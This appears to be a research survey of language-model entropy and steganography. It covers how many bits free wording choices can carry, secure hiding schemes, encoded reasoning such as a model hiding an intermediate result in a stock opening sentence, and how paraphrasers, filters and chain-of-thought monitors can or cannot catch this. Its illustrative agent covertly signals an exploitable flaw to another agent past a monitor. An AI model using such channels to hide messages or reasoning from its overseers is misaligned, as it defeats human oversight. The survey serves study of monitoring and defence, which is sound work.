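# Free choices in language model outputs and the information they can hide

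## Tokens, entropy and hidden messages

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. A token is a word or part of a word. At most points in a passage, grammar, spelling or fact leaves only one sensible continuation, but at some points several would do, and the program has to pick one. Sometimes the choice affects what the text says or what somebody does as a result, but often it affects only the wording, and a reader has no reason to care which option was picked. A writer could hide information in these wording choices without the reader noticing. Working out how much information fits there, and what can remove or detect it, takes both arithmetic and experiment.

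### From a prompt to a token

The model starts from a prompt, the text it has to continue, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary typically has about 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

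A separate step, called sampling, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A token with probability 0.25 comes up in about one draw in four. The program adds the token to the text, computes a new distribution for the longer text, and draws again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Only the draws involve chance, and a number called the seed fixes their sequence.

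Some distributions put nearly all the probability on one token, so the draw almost always picks it. Norelli and Bronstein give the example of "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", after which Llama 3 8B, a small open model, assigns more than 95% probability to "Caesar" as the next token.

Temperature, usually written τ, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the program draws a token. The program divides every score by τ and then applies the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. *Text Generation*, lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), explains that a temperature below 1 moves probability towards the frequent tokens and a temperature above 1 moves it towards the rare ones. Text becomes repetitive if the distribution is too sharp and incoherent if it is too flat. For example, two options with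 probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012 at τ = 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at τ = 2. Two options at 0.5 each stay at 0.5 at any temperature. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the 40 most probable.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Token entropy puts a number on how open a position is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

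H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The surprise of drawing token i is −log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability. This is 1 bit for a token with probability one half, 2 bits for one with probability one quarter, and more for rarer tokens. Entropy is the average surprise over many draws. It is 0 when one token is certain, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, 2 bits when four are, and log₂ N when N are. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore allows at most about 16.6 bits at one position, and the entropy at real positions is far lower.

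Some papers use the natural logarithm instead of log₂ and give their results in nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so a reader can be wrong by that factor if a paper omits the unit.

The entropy of a model's whole output is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, with each token's entropy averaged over the possible sequences of tokens before it. The entropies add because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

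### A short review

Suppose a model reviews a patch (a proposed change to a program) and writes eight tokens, counting each punctuation mark as part of its word: "Overall this patch is short. My verdict: approve". The example and its probabilities are invented.

The first token could equally well have been "Altogether", "Broadly" or "Generally", and "short" could equally well have been "brief". The final word is "approve" with probability 0.9 and "reject" with probability 0.1, regardless of which opening and synonym came before. At each of the other five tokens, one candidate has a probability of about 0.999.

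| Part of the review | Options | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | four, at 0.25 each | 2 bits |
| Five nearly forced tokens | one at about 0.999 in each position | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 bits |
| "Short" or "brief" | two, at 0.5 each | 1 bit |
| Verdict | approve 0.9, reject 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| Whole review | | about 3.5 bits |

The programmer who submitted the patch cares about one word, the verdict, which holds less than half a bit, about 13% of the total. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, not how important it is. If the chance of approval were 99.9%, the verdict would have almost no entropy, but the one rejection in a thousand might still be the most important review of the year.

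The verdict is a decision-relevant choice because it changes what the text says, or the answer or action that the text leads to. The opening and the synonym are free choices because no option changes the text's meaning or result. If reviews that began with "Broadly" rejected the patch three times in ten, while those with the other openings rejected it one time in ten, the opening would not be a free choice, even though all four words mean the same. A choice of wording can affect the tokens that come after it, and an experimenter can find out whether it does only by running the model onward from each option.

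Lowering the temperature affects the two kinds of choice differently. At τ = 0.5, the entropy of the verdict falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.1, while the opening and the synonym keep their full 3 bits because their options were already equally likely. A lower temperature therefore makes this reviewer's judgement more consistent but leaves its wording as varied as before. The wording becomes fixed only at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the most likely token and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

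### Meaning entropy and wording entropy

The same division applies to the entropy of the output as a whole. Group together all the texts that say the same thing. Meaning entropy is the uncertainty about which group the output will fall into, and wording entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the exact text once the group is settled. Because each text belongs to just one group, the two parts add up to the total:

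H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text, given its meaning)

For the review this is 3.52 = 0.47 + 3.05.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a way to estimate the first term, which they call semantic entropy. They sample several answers to a question and group two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Then they add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (1.36 bits) over its answers, but only 0.33 nats (0.47 bits) over their meanings. The patch verdict also has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its two outcomes have the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

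Work on semantic entropy aims to find out when a model is unsure of its facts, and for that purpose wording entropy is noise. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) likewise criticizes raw token uncertainty for mixing doubt about what to say with doubt about how to phrase it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well entropy predicted which of a model's answers were wrong, over 30 combinations of models and tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, entropy over meanings scored 0.790 and entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691.

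The line between meaning and wording is partly a matter of judgement, though. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups as answers to a question about the launch of a television service. This made the model look uncertain when for most purposes it was not. Similarly, a strict reader of the patch review might find "Broadly" more guarded than "Overall", and some of the opening's 2 bits would then count as meaning.

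Wording entropy is even harder to measure in longer texts. When the same researchers had a model regenerate single sentences of a biography, one attempt would cover the person's family and the next their profession, so the variation reflected the order of the facts more than doubt about them. The researchers had to break the biographies into separate claims first. More recently, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) relates token-level uncertainty to a tree of nested units of meaning. Its theory does not explicitly model word choice or syntax, and the paper presents the agreement it finds as evidence about one major component of the uncertainty, not as a full breakdown. For anything much longer than a sentence, a figure for wording entropy is an estimate that depends on how someone chose the groups.

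### The prisoners and the warden

Wording entropy makes it harder to tell whether an answer is right, but it also lets someone hide a message in the choice of wording.

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary-looking text, picture or recording so that nobody notices it. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) distinguishes it from cryptography, which hides what a message says but not that it exists. The difference matters when the existence of a message is incriminating. For example, encrypted messages between a soldier and a hostile government would incriminate the soldier even if nobody else could read them.

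The standard setting is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letters that pass through the warden, who reads them all and will stop the correspondence at the first sign of a cipher. The warden allows the letters because a forged or altered one might deceive a prisoner. The prisoners accept the terms because they cannot coordinate without letters, but they need a hidden second channel inside them. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly transmit more than the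 treaty allowed.

The patch review can serve as such a letter. The prisoners agree beforehand that the four openings stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and that "short" stands for 0 and "brief" for 1. Each review then carries a 3-bit hidden message, called the payload, while still giving an honest verdict. Three bits are enough to pick out one of eight prearranged meanings.

The usual assumption is that the warden knows everything about the method except a secret key that the prisoners share. If they use the key to scramble the payload so that its bits look random, each opening appears in a quarter of the reviews and each synonym in half, as in ordinary sampling, so counting words will not help the warden. The verdict cannot carry a whole random bit unnoticed, because "reject" would then appear in half of all reviews instead of the normal one in ten, and both the warden and the programmers would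 see the change. The theory of capacity, meaning the most payload that a text can carry under stated conditions, covers how far this reasoning extends to arbitrary texts.

A warden can also alter messages instead of only reading them. Anderson and Petitcolas call such an opponent active, and one who only watches the traffic passive. They describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had guessed that the choice between two synonyms might be a signal, and removed it without changing the news. The modern counterpart is the paraphraser, a model that rewords a text while keeping its meaning. A good one would preserve the verdict of the patch review and scramble the 3 bits.

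### Encoded reasoning

Models usually do better on hard problems if they write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes its later tokens from text that includes this reasoning, so the chain of thought works as a scratchpad as well as an explanation.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways a model's written reasoning could misrepresent how the model reaches its answer. For instance, the answer might be fixed before the reasoning begins, in which case the written steps would not affect it. Another is encoded reasoning, in which punctuation, word choice or phrasing carries information that improves the model's answer but that a human reader cannot make out. More generally, encoded reasoning is any reasoning that a model carries in features of its text that a reader would not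 recognize as reasoning.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes how a model can hide information in free choices, by picking among phrasings that are equally good for the user and decoding its own picks later in the text. In a toy case, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to match its political answers to the user's leanings, which required working out an election year from a short biography. They assigned a stock opening sentence to each of 18 possible years. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972. The opening sentence looks like filler to a reader, but it records an intermediate result that holds up to 4.2 bits and that the model can use when it answers.

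The prisoners' problem fits this case imperfectly. The sender and the receiver are the same model, which makes agreeing on a code easier. But a prisoner knows the message before writing the letter, while a model that reasons in code has to compute as it writes, reading back each step to work out the next. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) treats hiding a message and reasoning in code as separate abilities, and finds the second harder to learn.

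The 2026 paper uses "encoded reasoning" only for reasoning that is illegible but undisguised, such as a string of apparently meaningless words. It uses "steganographic reasoning" for reasoning hidden in text that seems to be about something else. In the 2023 papers, encoded reasoning was a form of steganography. A finding that models readily learn encoded reasoning is therefore a much weaker claim in the 2026 paper than it would have been in 2023.

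### What is at stake for a monitor

A monitor is a person or program that checks a model's outputs for unwanted content or behaviour. Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and no human could read everything these agents write. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say it is common to have one language model review another's actions, chain of thought, or both. They also found that many of the properties these checks rely on are weakening.

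AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: a model's internal computations, its chain of thought, its actions, and its communication with other AI systems. Hidden messages most directly threaten oversight of that communication. For example, an agent that reviews patches could use an accurate, unremarkable review to secretly tell a second agent which of eight files has an exploitable flaw, and the monitor between them would let the review through.

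Encoded reasoning threatens the use of a model's chain of thought for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several organisations, recommends such monitoring alongside other safeguards, and describes it as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Schulz and colleagues point out that some tasks take so many steps that a model cannot do them without writing the steps down. If a model has carried out such a task and its chain of thought shows no trace of other planning that would also take many written steps, such as planning a sabotage, then it did not do that planning. This inference holds only if the model cannot plan in text that appears to be about something else. When Schulz and colleagues wrote, in September 2026, nobody had observed a production model doing this. They offer three possible explanations: current training gives little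 reward for hiding reasoning, models have too little control over their own chains of thought, or the skill is hard to learn even under pressure.

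## What theory says about how much a text can hide

The prisoners' code hid 3 bits in a patch review with about 3.5 bits of entropy. No code could hide 10 bits there without changing how often each possible review appears, and a warden who knows the usual frequencies could notice the change.

### The entropy bound

The program that samples a model's text needs random bits. For example, it needs two, the equivalent of two coin tosses, to pick one of the review's four opening words. The prisoners' code works because two scrambled message bits can replace those coin tosses. The opening word can't carry a third bit, because eight possible messages would have to share four words. *L² · M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (Gaure, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) treats model output as this kind of channel and takes the entropy of each token as the most bits that the choice of that token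 can carry.

The same limit applies to whole texts. Let X be the payload and T the text. The mutual information I(X; T) is the number of bits that a reader learns about X, on average, by seeing T:

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X) ≤ H(T)

The term H(T | X) is the uncertainty about the text that remains after learning the payload. It cannot be negative, so the payload cannot exceed the entropy of the text, H(T). If hiding the message leaves the distribution of texts unchanged, H(T) is the entropy of the model's ordinary output, which is 3.52 bits for the review. A key does not raise the limit, because it can only reduce the receiver's uncertainty about the text.

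The bound is an average over texts. The corresponding figure for a single text is its total surprise, about 3.2 bits for a review that approves the patch and 6.3 bits for the rarer review that rejects it. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) uses this total as the text's theoretical capacity and rates a method by the fraction of that capacity the hidden bits fill.

A model can sometimes produce the same string of characters from different sequences of tokens, and a receiver who sees only the characters cannot tell which sequence the program drew. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) therefore derives its upper bound on hidden information from the distribution over visible strings. The entropy of this distribution is never higher than that of the token sequences and can be lower.

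### Two definitions of undetectable

In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how far hidden messages disturb a distribution. Let P be the distribution of ordinary texts, known as covertexts, and Q the distribution of texts that hide a message. The relative entropy between them, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where the sum runs over all texts t. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Under Cachin's definition a scheme is ε-secure if D is less than ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero. Perfect security defeats every possible test, even by a warden with unlimited computing power.

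A small positive ε still protects the sender. Filler's dissertation on hiding messages in digital images shows that a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction e^(−ε) of the texts with hidden messages, where ε is in nats. At ε = 0.01, the warden misses at least 99% of them.

D becomes large if the prisoners hide a full random bit in the verdict of each patch review. The rejection rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes D 0.53 bits per review. Divergences add up across independent reviews, so after twenty reviews D exceeds 10 bits and the warden has little doubt that the prisoners are hiding something.

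Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replace the all-powerful warden with one who has limited computing time. They define secrecy through a game. The warden can draw any number of ordinary texts, and then gets a device that accepts messages and returns texts. The device either hides the messages in those texts or ignores them and returns ordinary texts of the same length, and the warden has to say which. The warden's advantage is the difference between how often the warden answers "hiding" in the two cases. A scheme is secret if no warden with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

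This weaker requirement lets the prisoners use a short key. To make a payload look perfectly random, they in general need a key as long as the message. If the warden's computing time is limited, they can stretch a short key into a long sequence that only looks random. Hopper and colleagues proved that secret schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions.

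The proof also requires some uncertainty in every block of text. Each block's minimum entropy, which is the surprise of its most likely version, must exceed 1 bit, so no version can have a probability of one half or more. The verdict alone doesn't meet this requirement, because "approve" has a probability of 0.9. A whole review does, because its most likely version has a probability of about 0.11, which gives a minimum entropy of about 3.2 bits.

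The sender in this proof needs only to draw samples, without knowing their probabilities. But the samples have to be perfect, so the sender must be able to return to the same point in a conversation and draw again independently. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions, since a human source may be unable to do it. A language model suits the proof much better, because a program can run it from the same text any number of times.

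### Perfect schemes exist

For two decades after Cachin's definition, the known perfectly secure schemes covered only restricted kinds of covertext. Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that such schemes can carry a steady number of bits per unit of cover. Their basic set-up assumes that the units are independent of one another. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended perfect security to sources in which each unit depends on a limited number of earlier ones. For these sources, the number of hidden bits per unit approaches the entropy of the source as the blocks grow longer, so a sender can nearly reach the entropy bound.

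Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022) that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between the encrypted message and the covertext. A coupling is a joint distribution over two quantities that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged.

A coupling of one random bit with the patch verdict could look like this:

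| | Approve | Reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit is 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the usual verdict rates, so a warden who counts rejections finds nothing unusual. "Reject" tells the receiver that the bit is 1, but "approve" leaves the receiver nearly as uncertain as before. On average, the receiver learns about 0.11 bits per verdict, well below the verdict's entropy of 0.47 bits. To get closer to that bound, the sender has to spread a longer message over many verdicts at once.

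Many couplings are possible, and the most efficient are those with the least joint entropy. The reason is that

I(X; T) = H(X) + H(T) − H(X, T)

and perfect security fixes H(T) at the entropy of the covertext, while the message fixes H(X). Only the joint entropy H(X, T) is left to vary, so minimizing it maximizes the information that gets through. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Fast approximations come within about 0.53 bits of it, according to Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*. An approximation costs capacity but not secrecy, because its result is still a true coupling.

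Whole texts have too many possible versions for even these approximations, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues build the coupling one token at a time. In their tests on GPT-2, an early language model, and on models of speech and images, the measured divergence was no larger than the rounding error of the arithmetic. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) list several later methods that also leave the distribution exactly as it was. They describe doing this with guaranteed recovery of the message and little computation as an open problem.

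### Why a text needs surprise before it can hide anything

Hiding information is harder when the sender has only one short key and keeps no record of past messages, and the warden can query the model repeatedly. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) shows how to hide a payload under these conditions. In one example, Llama 2 writes an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and the text hides the user's initials, encoded as 10 bits. The receiver needs the key but not the prompt to recover them.

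If the key alone determined every draw, the same prompt would always produce the same response, and the warden could detect the scheme by sending a prompt twice. Zamir's scheme therefore starts each response with ordinary random draws and adds up their surprise. When the total reaches a threshold λ, the passage so far has a probability of at most 2^(−λ), so it will almost certainly never occur again. From then on, the key and this passage together can determine the draws without visible repetition. The key is also λ bits long. At 128 bits, a common length in cryptography, the sender would have to write the equivalent of about 37 patch reviews before hiding anything.

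The surprise must also be spread through the text. Otherwise one very unlikely token could raise the total while all the others were almost fully predictable. Zamir requires every long run of r tokens to have a surprise of at least the order of √r, and argues that natural language easily meets this because its entropy per word is roughly constant. Under these conditions, the payload the receiver can recover grows in proportion to the length of the response. A model that always gives the same response to a prompt has no entropy, so it cannot carry a payload undetectably.

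The prisoners can hide 3 bits in their first review because they scramble each letter with fresh key bits. One of Hopper and colleagues' protocols also avoids the need for a long stretch of text before hiding begins. Its sender and receiver keep a synchronized counter so that no two blocks use the same pseudorandom values. Zamir's threshold therefore results from doing without such a record, and short texts are safe from hidden messages only if the sender has no method of avoiding it.

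### What remains after a paraphrase

The entropy bound does not distinguish between the verdict and the synonyms. To see what a paraphraser can remove, let G be the group of texts with the same meaning to which T belongs. Working out the entropy of T and G together in either order gives

H(T, G) = H(T) + H(G | T) = H(G) + H(T | G)

The text determines its group, so H(G | T) is zero and H(T) is the sum of the meaning entropy H(G) and the wording entropy H(T | G).

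Now suppose that a paraphraser looks only at the meaning G and writes a new text R, making any random choices of its own independently. The payload can then reach R only through G. A result known as the data-processing inequality gives

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; G) ≤ H(G)

In the proof, a reader who already knows G learns nothing more about X from the new text R, because everything in R comes from G and from choices unrelated to X. G and R together therefore give no more information about X than G alone. R alone cannot give more than the two together, so it cannot give more than G.

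For the patch review, this limit is 0.47 bits, and the prisoners could reach it only by moving part of their payload from the wording into the verdict. The limit applies to each review separately, so a hundred independent reviews could still carry up to 47 bits through the paraphraser.

The figure of 0.47 also depends on the usual rejection rate. A prisoner willing to reject half of all patches could send a full bit through the paraphraser with each verdict, but some reviews would be wrong and the prisoner would be easy to detect.

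### Getting past a filter

Many monitors do not compare frequencies. A filter, for example, might read each review separately and accept or block it by a fixed rule. A sender who only has to pass this filter can use all the accepted reviews equally often. If there are N accepted reviews, each carries log₂ N bits, regardless of how likely the model would have been to write it.

The review has four possible openings, two synonyms and two verdicts, so it has 16 likely versions and can hide 4 bits, slightly more than its entropy of 3.52 bits. Suppose that each of the five nearly forced tokens also has one rare alternative that the filter would accept. The number of acceptable reviews rises to 512, and a sender can hide 9 bits. Those five positions add 5 bits to what a sender can hide but only about 0.05 bits to the entropy.

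The difference can become enormous in long texts. Mudumbai and Bell (2024) argue in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprise per token in a long model output settles near the average entropy of the distributions from which the program drew the tokens. Nearly all long outputs therefore fall into a "typical set", which is a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts. If a filter accepts anything grammatical, the sender can also use the texts outside this set to hide information.

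A filter that knew the model and prompt could also block texts whose total surprise was far from the usual figure H. Each remaining text would have a probability of about 2^(−H), and because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, there could be only about 2^H of them. The limit would fall back to roughly H bits, even if the filter never identified a hidden message.

### The square-root law

A sender who matches the distribution of the covertext exactly can hide an amount of information that grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the match is slightly wrong, the amount the sender can hide securely grows only with the square root of the space available, which is known as the square-root law (Ker, 2010, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*).

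Suppose ordinary reviewers write "brief" in 50% of reviews and "short" in the rest, but the prisoners think the figure is 60% and encode their messages so that "brief" appears at that rate. Over 100 reviews, this produces about 10 extra uses of "brief", while chance typically moves the count by 5. Over 10,000 reviews, it produces about 1,000 extra uses, while chance typically moves the count by 50. The excess grows in proportion to the number of reviews, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so a warden who waits long enough will detect the difference.

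The prisoners can hide messages in only some of the reviews. To keep the excess at twice the usual chance variation, they can use all of 100 reviews, but only 1,000 of 10,000 and 10,000 of a million. With a hundred times as many reviews, they can hide only ten times as many messages.

Filler proves the law for a series of n independent yes-or-no choices. Let p be the usual rate of "yes", q the rate in the choices that the sender replaces, and β the fraction replaced. For small β the relative entropy in nats is approximately

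D ≈ n β² (p − q)² / [2p(1 − p)]

To keep D constant as n grows, β must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of replaced choices, βn, grows as √n. A sender can hide somewhat more by also encoding information in the positions of the replaced choices. This raises the limit to the order of √n log n, which still grows more slowly than the length of the text.

The choices in ordinary text depend on one another. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before, provided that the sender alters the elements independently. Experiments on compressed photographs also fit the law. With one method of hiding messages in them, the payload that produced a fixed rate of detection errors grew as about the 0.53 power of the image size, where the law predicts 0.5. These experiments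 do not show that the same exponent holds for prose.

Whether the square-root law applies to a language model depends on what the warden takes as normal. If the covertext is the model's own output, a sender who runs that model knows the exact probabilities, so the law does not apply. If the text has to pass as a person's writing or another model's output, the sender can only approximate the probabilities of normal text. The same problem arises if training a model to hide messages shifts its ordinary wording. The law usually assumes that the warden knows the covertext perfectly, but *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) derives a parallel result for a warden whose knowledge is imperfect.

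Errors about context can be worse than errors about frequency. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich's *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* shows that a sender who knows too little about how each part of a text depends on earlier parts can fail catastrophically. Prisoners who used each sentence at its normal overall rate could still write a review that praises a patch in one line and rejects it as unusable in the next.

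### Keys, prompts and control of the draws

All the secure schemes described here depend on something that the sender and receiver share and the warden lacks. Two copies of a model share their weights, the numbers set by training, but a company that monitors its own model has them too, so it could run a third copy and read whatever the second can. A channel without a secret key is also easier to disrupt. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that the number of errors needed to disrupt a keyless channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length, so spreading a message over a longer text makes it more fragile. Even with a key, Zamir's scheme is not very robust to edits.

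The receiver may also need to reconstruct the model's probabilities. In Gaure and colleagues' scheme, the receiver needs the same model, settings and prompt to do this. Differences in tokenization and small inconsistencies in computation can make the receiver misread the message, and Yan and colleagues list both among the practical problems. Zamir's receiver does not need the prompt.

A warden who does not know the prompt has to treat a wider range of texts as normal. A request for a strict review might raise the rejection rate to one half, so a warden who did not know whether the programmer had made such a request could not treat frequent rejections as suspicious. The relevant entropy is therefore the warden's uncertainty, which can be higher than the model's entropy for any one prompt. It can also be lower, because a warden who knows the prompt, the model and the seed should be able to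 predict the output exactly. Checks that replay the generation rely on this.

The limit after paraphrasing depends on what the paraphraser counts as meaning and what it counts as wording. If it treats "Broadly" as more guarded than the other three openings and preserves the difference, the meaning entropy grows by 0.81 bits and the limit rises from 0.47 bits to 1.28, even though the model and the reviews are the same. A paraphraser that preserves more of a text's tone, emphasis and order also leaves more places to hide a message.

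These proofs also assume that the sender controls the random draws. Someone who runs the sampling program does control them, but the model does not, because it only supplies the probabilities. To write "Broadly" on purpose, a model would have to put nearly all its probability on that word, and a monitor that could read the probabilities would find almost no entropy where there are normally 2 bits. A monitor that saw only the finished text could not detect this drop. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) treats classical security as a special case of a framework built around a measure called the steganographic gap.

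No theorem can establish whether any language model hides messages. The proofs assume a sender that already has a method and something to hide, and they do not show whether training would ever produce such a sender. Tests of the outputs alone cannot rule out hidden messages either, because a perfectly secure scheme produces texts with the same distribution as innocent texts. Any test of those texts therefore gives each result with the same probability whether or not there is a message.

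## How entropy is spread over model outputs

The amount of information a text can hide depends on how much entropy the model produces and where in the text it falls. In measurements on real models, as in the patch review, entropy is spread unevenly and most tokens are nearly forced. The total entropy varies widely with the kind of text and the model's training.

### Half the tokens are nearly forced

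*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model was working on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, at a temperature of 1. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 at only 20%.

The paper's formula uses "log" without giving a base. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) defines token entropy with the same formula, using the natural logarithm, which is also the default in most machine-learning software. The figures are probably in nats. If so, the two thresholds are 0.014 bits and 0.97 bits.

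If a position with 0.014 bits of entropy has just one alternative to the leading token, the model picks that alternative about once in 770 draws. A position with 0.97 bits is almost as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Because a fifth of the tokens exceed 0.97 bits, the average over all tokens is above 0.19 bits, and a solution of 10,000 tokens has at least about 1,900 bits. A larger Qwen model in the same study wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per problem. This total entropy includes changes in argument as well as wording.

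Wang and colleagues also listed the 100 tokens with the highest average entropy and the 100 with the lowest, excluding tokens that appeared 100 times or fewer. Many of the high-entropy tokens link steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "assume". The low-entropy tokens are mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. Each token's entropy is averaged over the positions where it appears, and it can vary widely between them, so a model may have almost no plausible alternative to "because" in one sentence but many in another.

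### Testing the high-entropy tokens

Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, because they seem to determine which way the reasoning goes. To test this, they set one temperature for positions above the 0.97-bit threshold and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved the scores, but raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

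The nonsense arises because a higher temperature makes unlikely alternatives more common, and at a nearly forced position the alternative is usually a mistake. At a temperature of 2, the alternative that the model picked once in 770 draws would come up about once in 29. The result for the forks suggests that some variety there helps the model find a solution. But the experiment changed the temperature at all the forks together, so it cannot show which ones affected the answer.

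Wang and colleagues then studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems with known answers, and the tokens of successful attempts become more likely while those of failed attempts become less likely. They compared the usual method, which learns from every token, with a version that learned only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

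| Model size (parameters) | 2024, all tokens | 2024, top 20% | 2025, all tokens | 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| 14 billion | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| 32 billion | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Learning only from the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. However, focusing on the forks brought a negligible gain in the smallest model. The researchers also considered a similar test on a Llama model less convincing because its scores were low with either method.

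*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that uses the same inequality as the bound on hidden messages. The information that a token gives about whether the answer will be correct cannot, on average, exceed the token's entropy. A model can therefore learn little from low-entropy tokens, but may learn anything from nothing to a lot from high-entropy ones. When He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on successful attempts, reaching the same average score took 5.5 times as many steps with the low-entropy tokens as with the high-entropy ones.

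The high-entropy positions also stayed mostly the same after training. Wang and colleagues took text written by the trained 14-billion-parameter model and computed the entropy at each position under both that model and the original. They then compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy under each model. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%, while unrelated sets would overlap by about 20%.

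### The same pattern in other reasoning models

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, repeated the measurement on 45.9 million tokens from three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using seven sets of problems. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and those that contributed most were again mainly transition words. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HTPO*, found the same classes of words at the highest and lowest entropies in over a million tokens. They again used Qwen3-8B and mathematics, so their result tests the pattern on new problems more than on a new kind of model.

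More entropy at the forks does not always mean better reasoning. Guan and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which the model found the correct answer, made a mistake while checking it, and then got stuck repeating "wait" and "but". Their method stops the reasoning when the average entropy of recent tokens rises too far above the average so far, and it did better than letting the model finish. Yao and colleagues also found higher entropy at the forks in wrong answers than in correct ones.

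Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, reached a different result using 512 responses from Qwen3-14B to each AIME 2025 problem. Average entropy did not separate good reasoning from bad, even when they averaged only the 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy. The sum of entropy over those tokens did, and it was higher for better reasoning. But longer responses have more tokens in the top 0.5%, so the sum partly measures length. A model trained on the fifth of their mathematics data with the highest sums averaged 31.3% on seven tests, compared with 23.9% for a random fifth. Training on the longest fifth gave 29.1%, about 70% of the same improvement.

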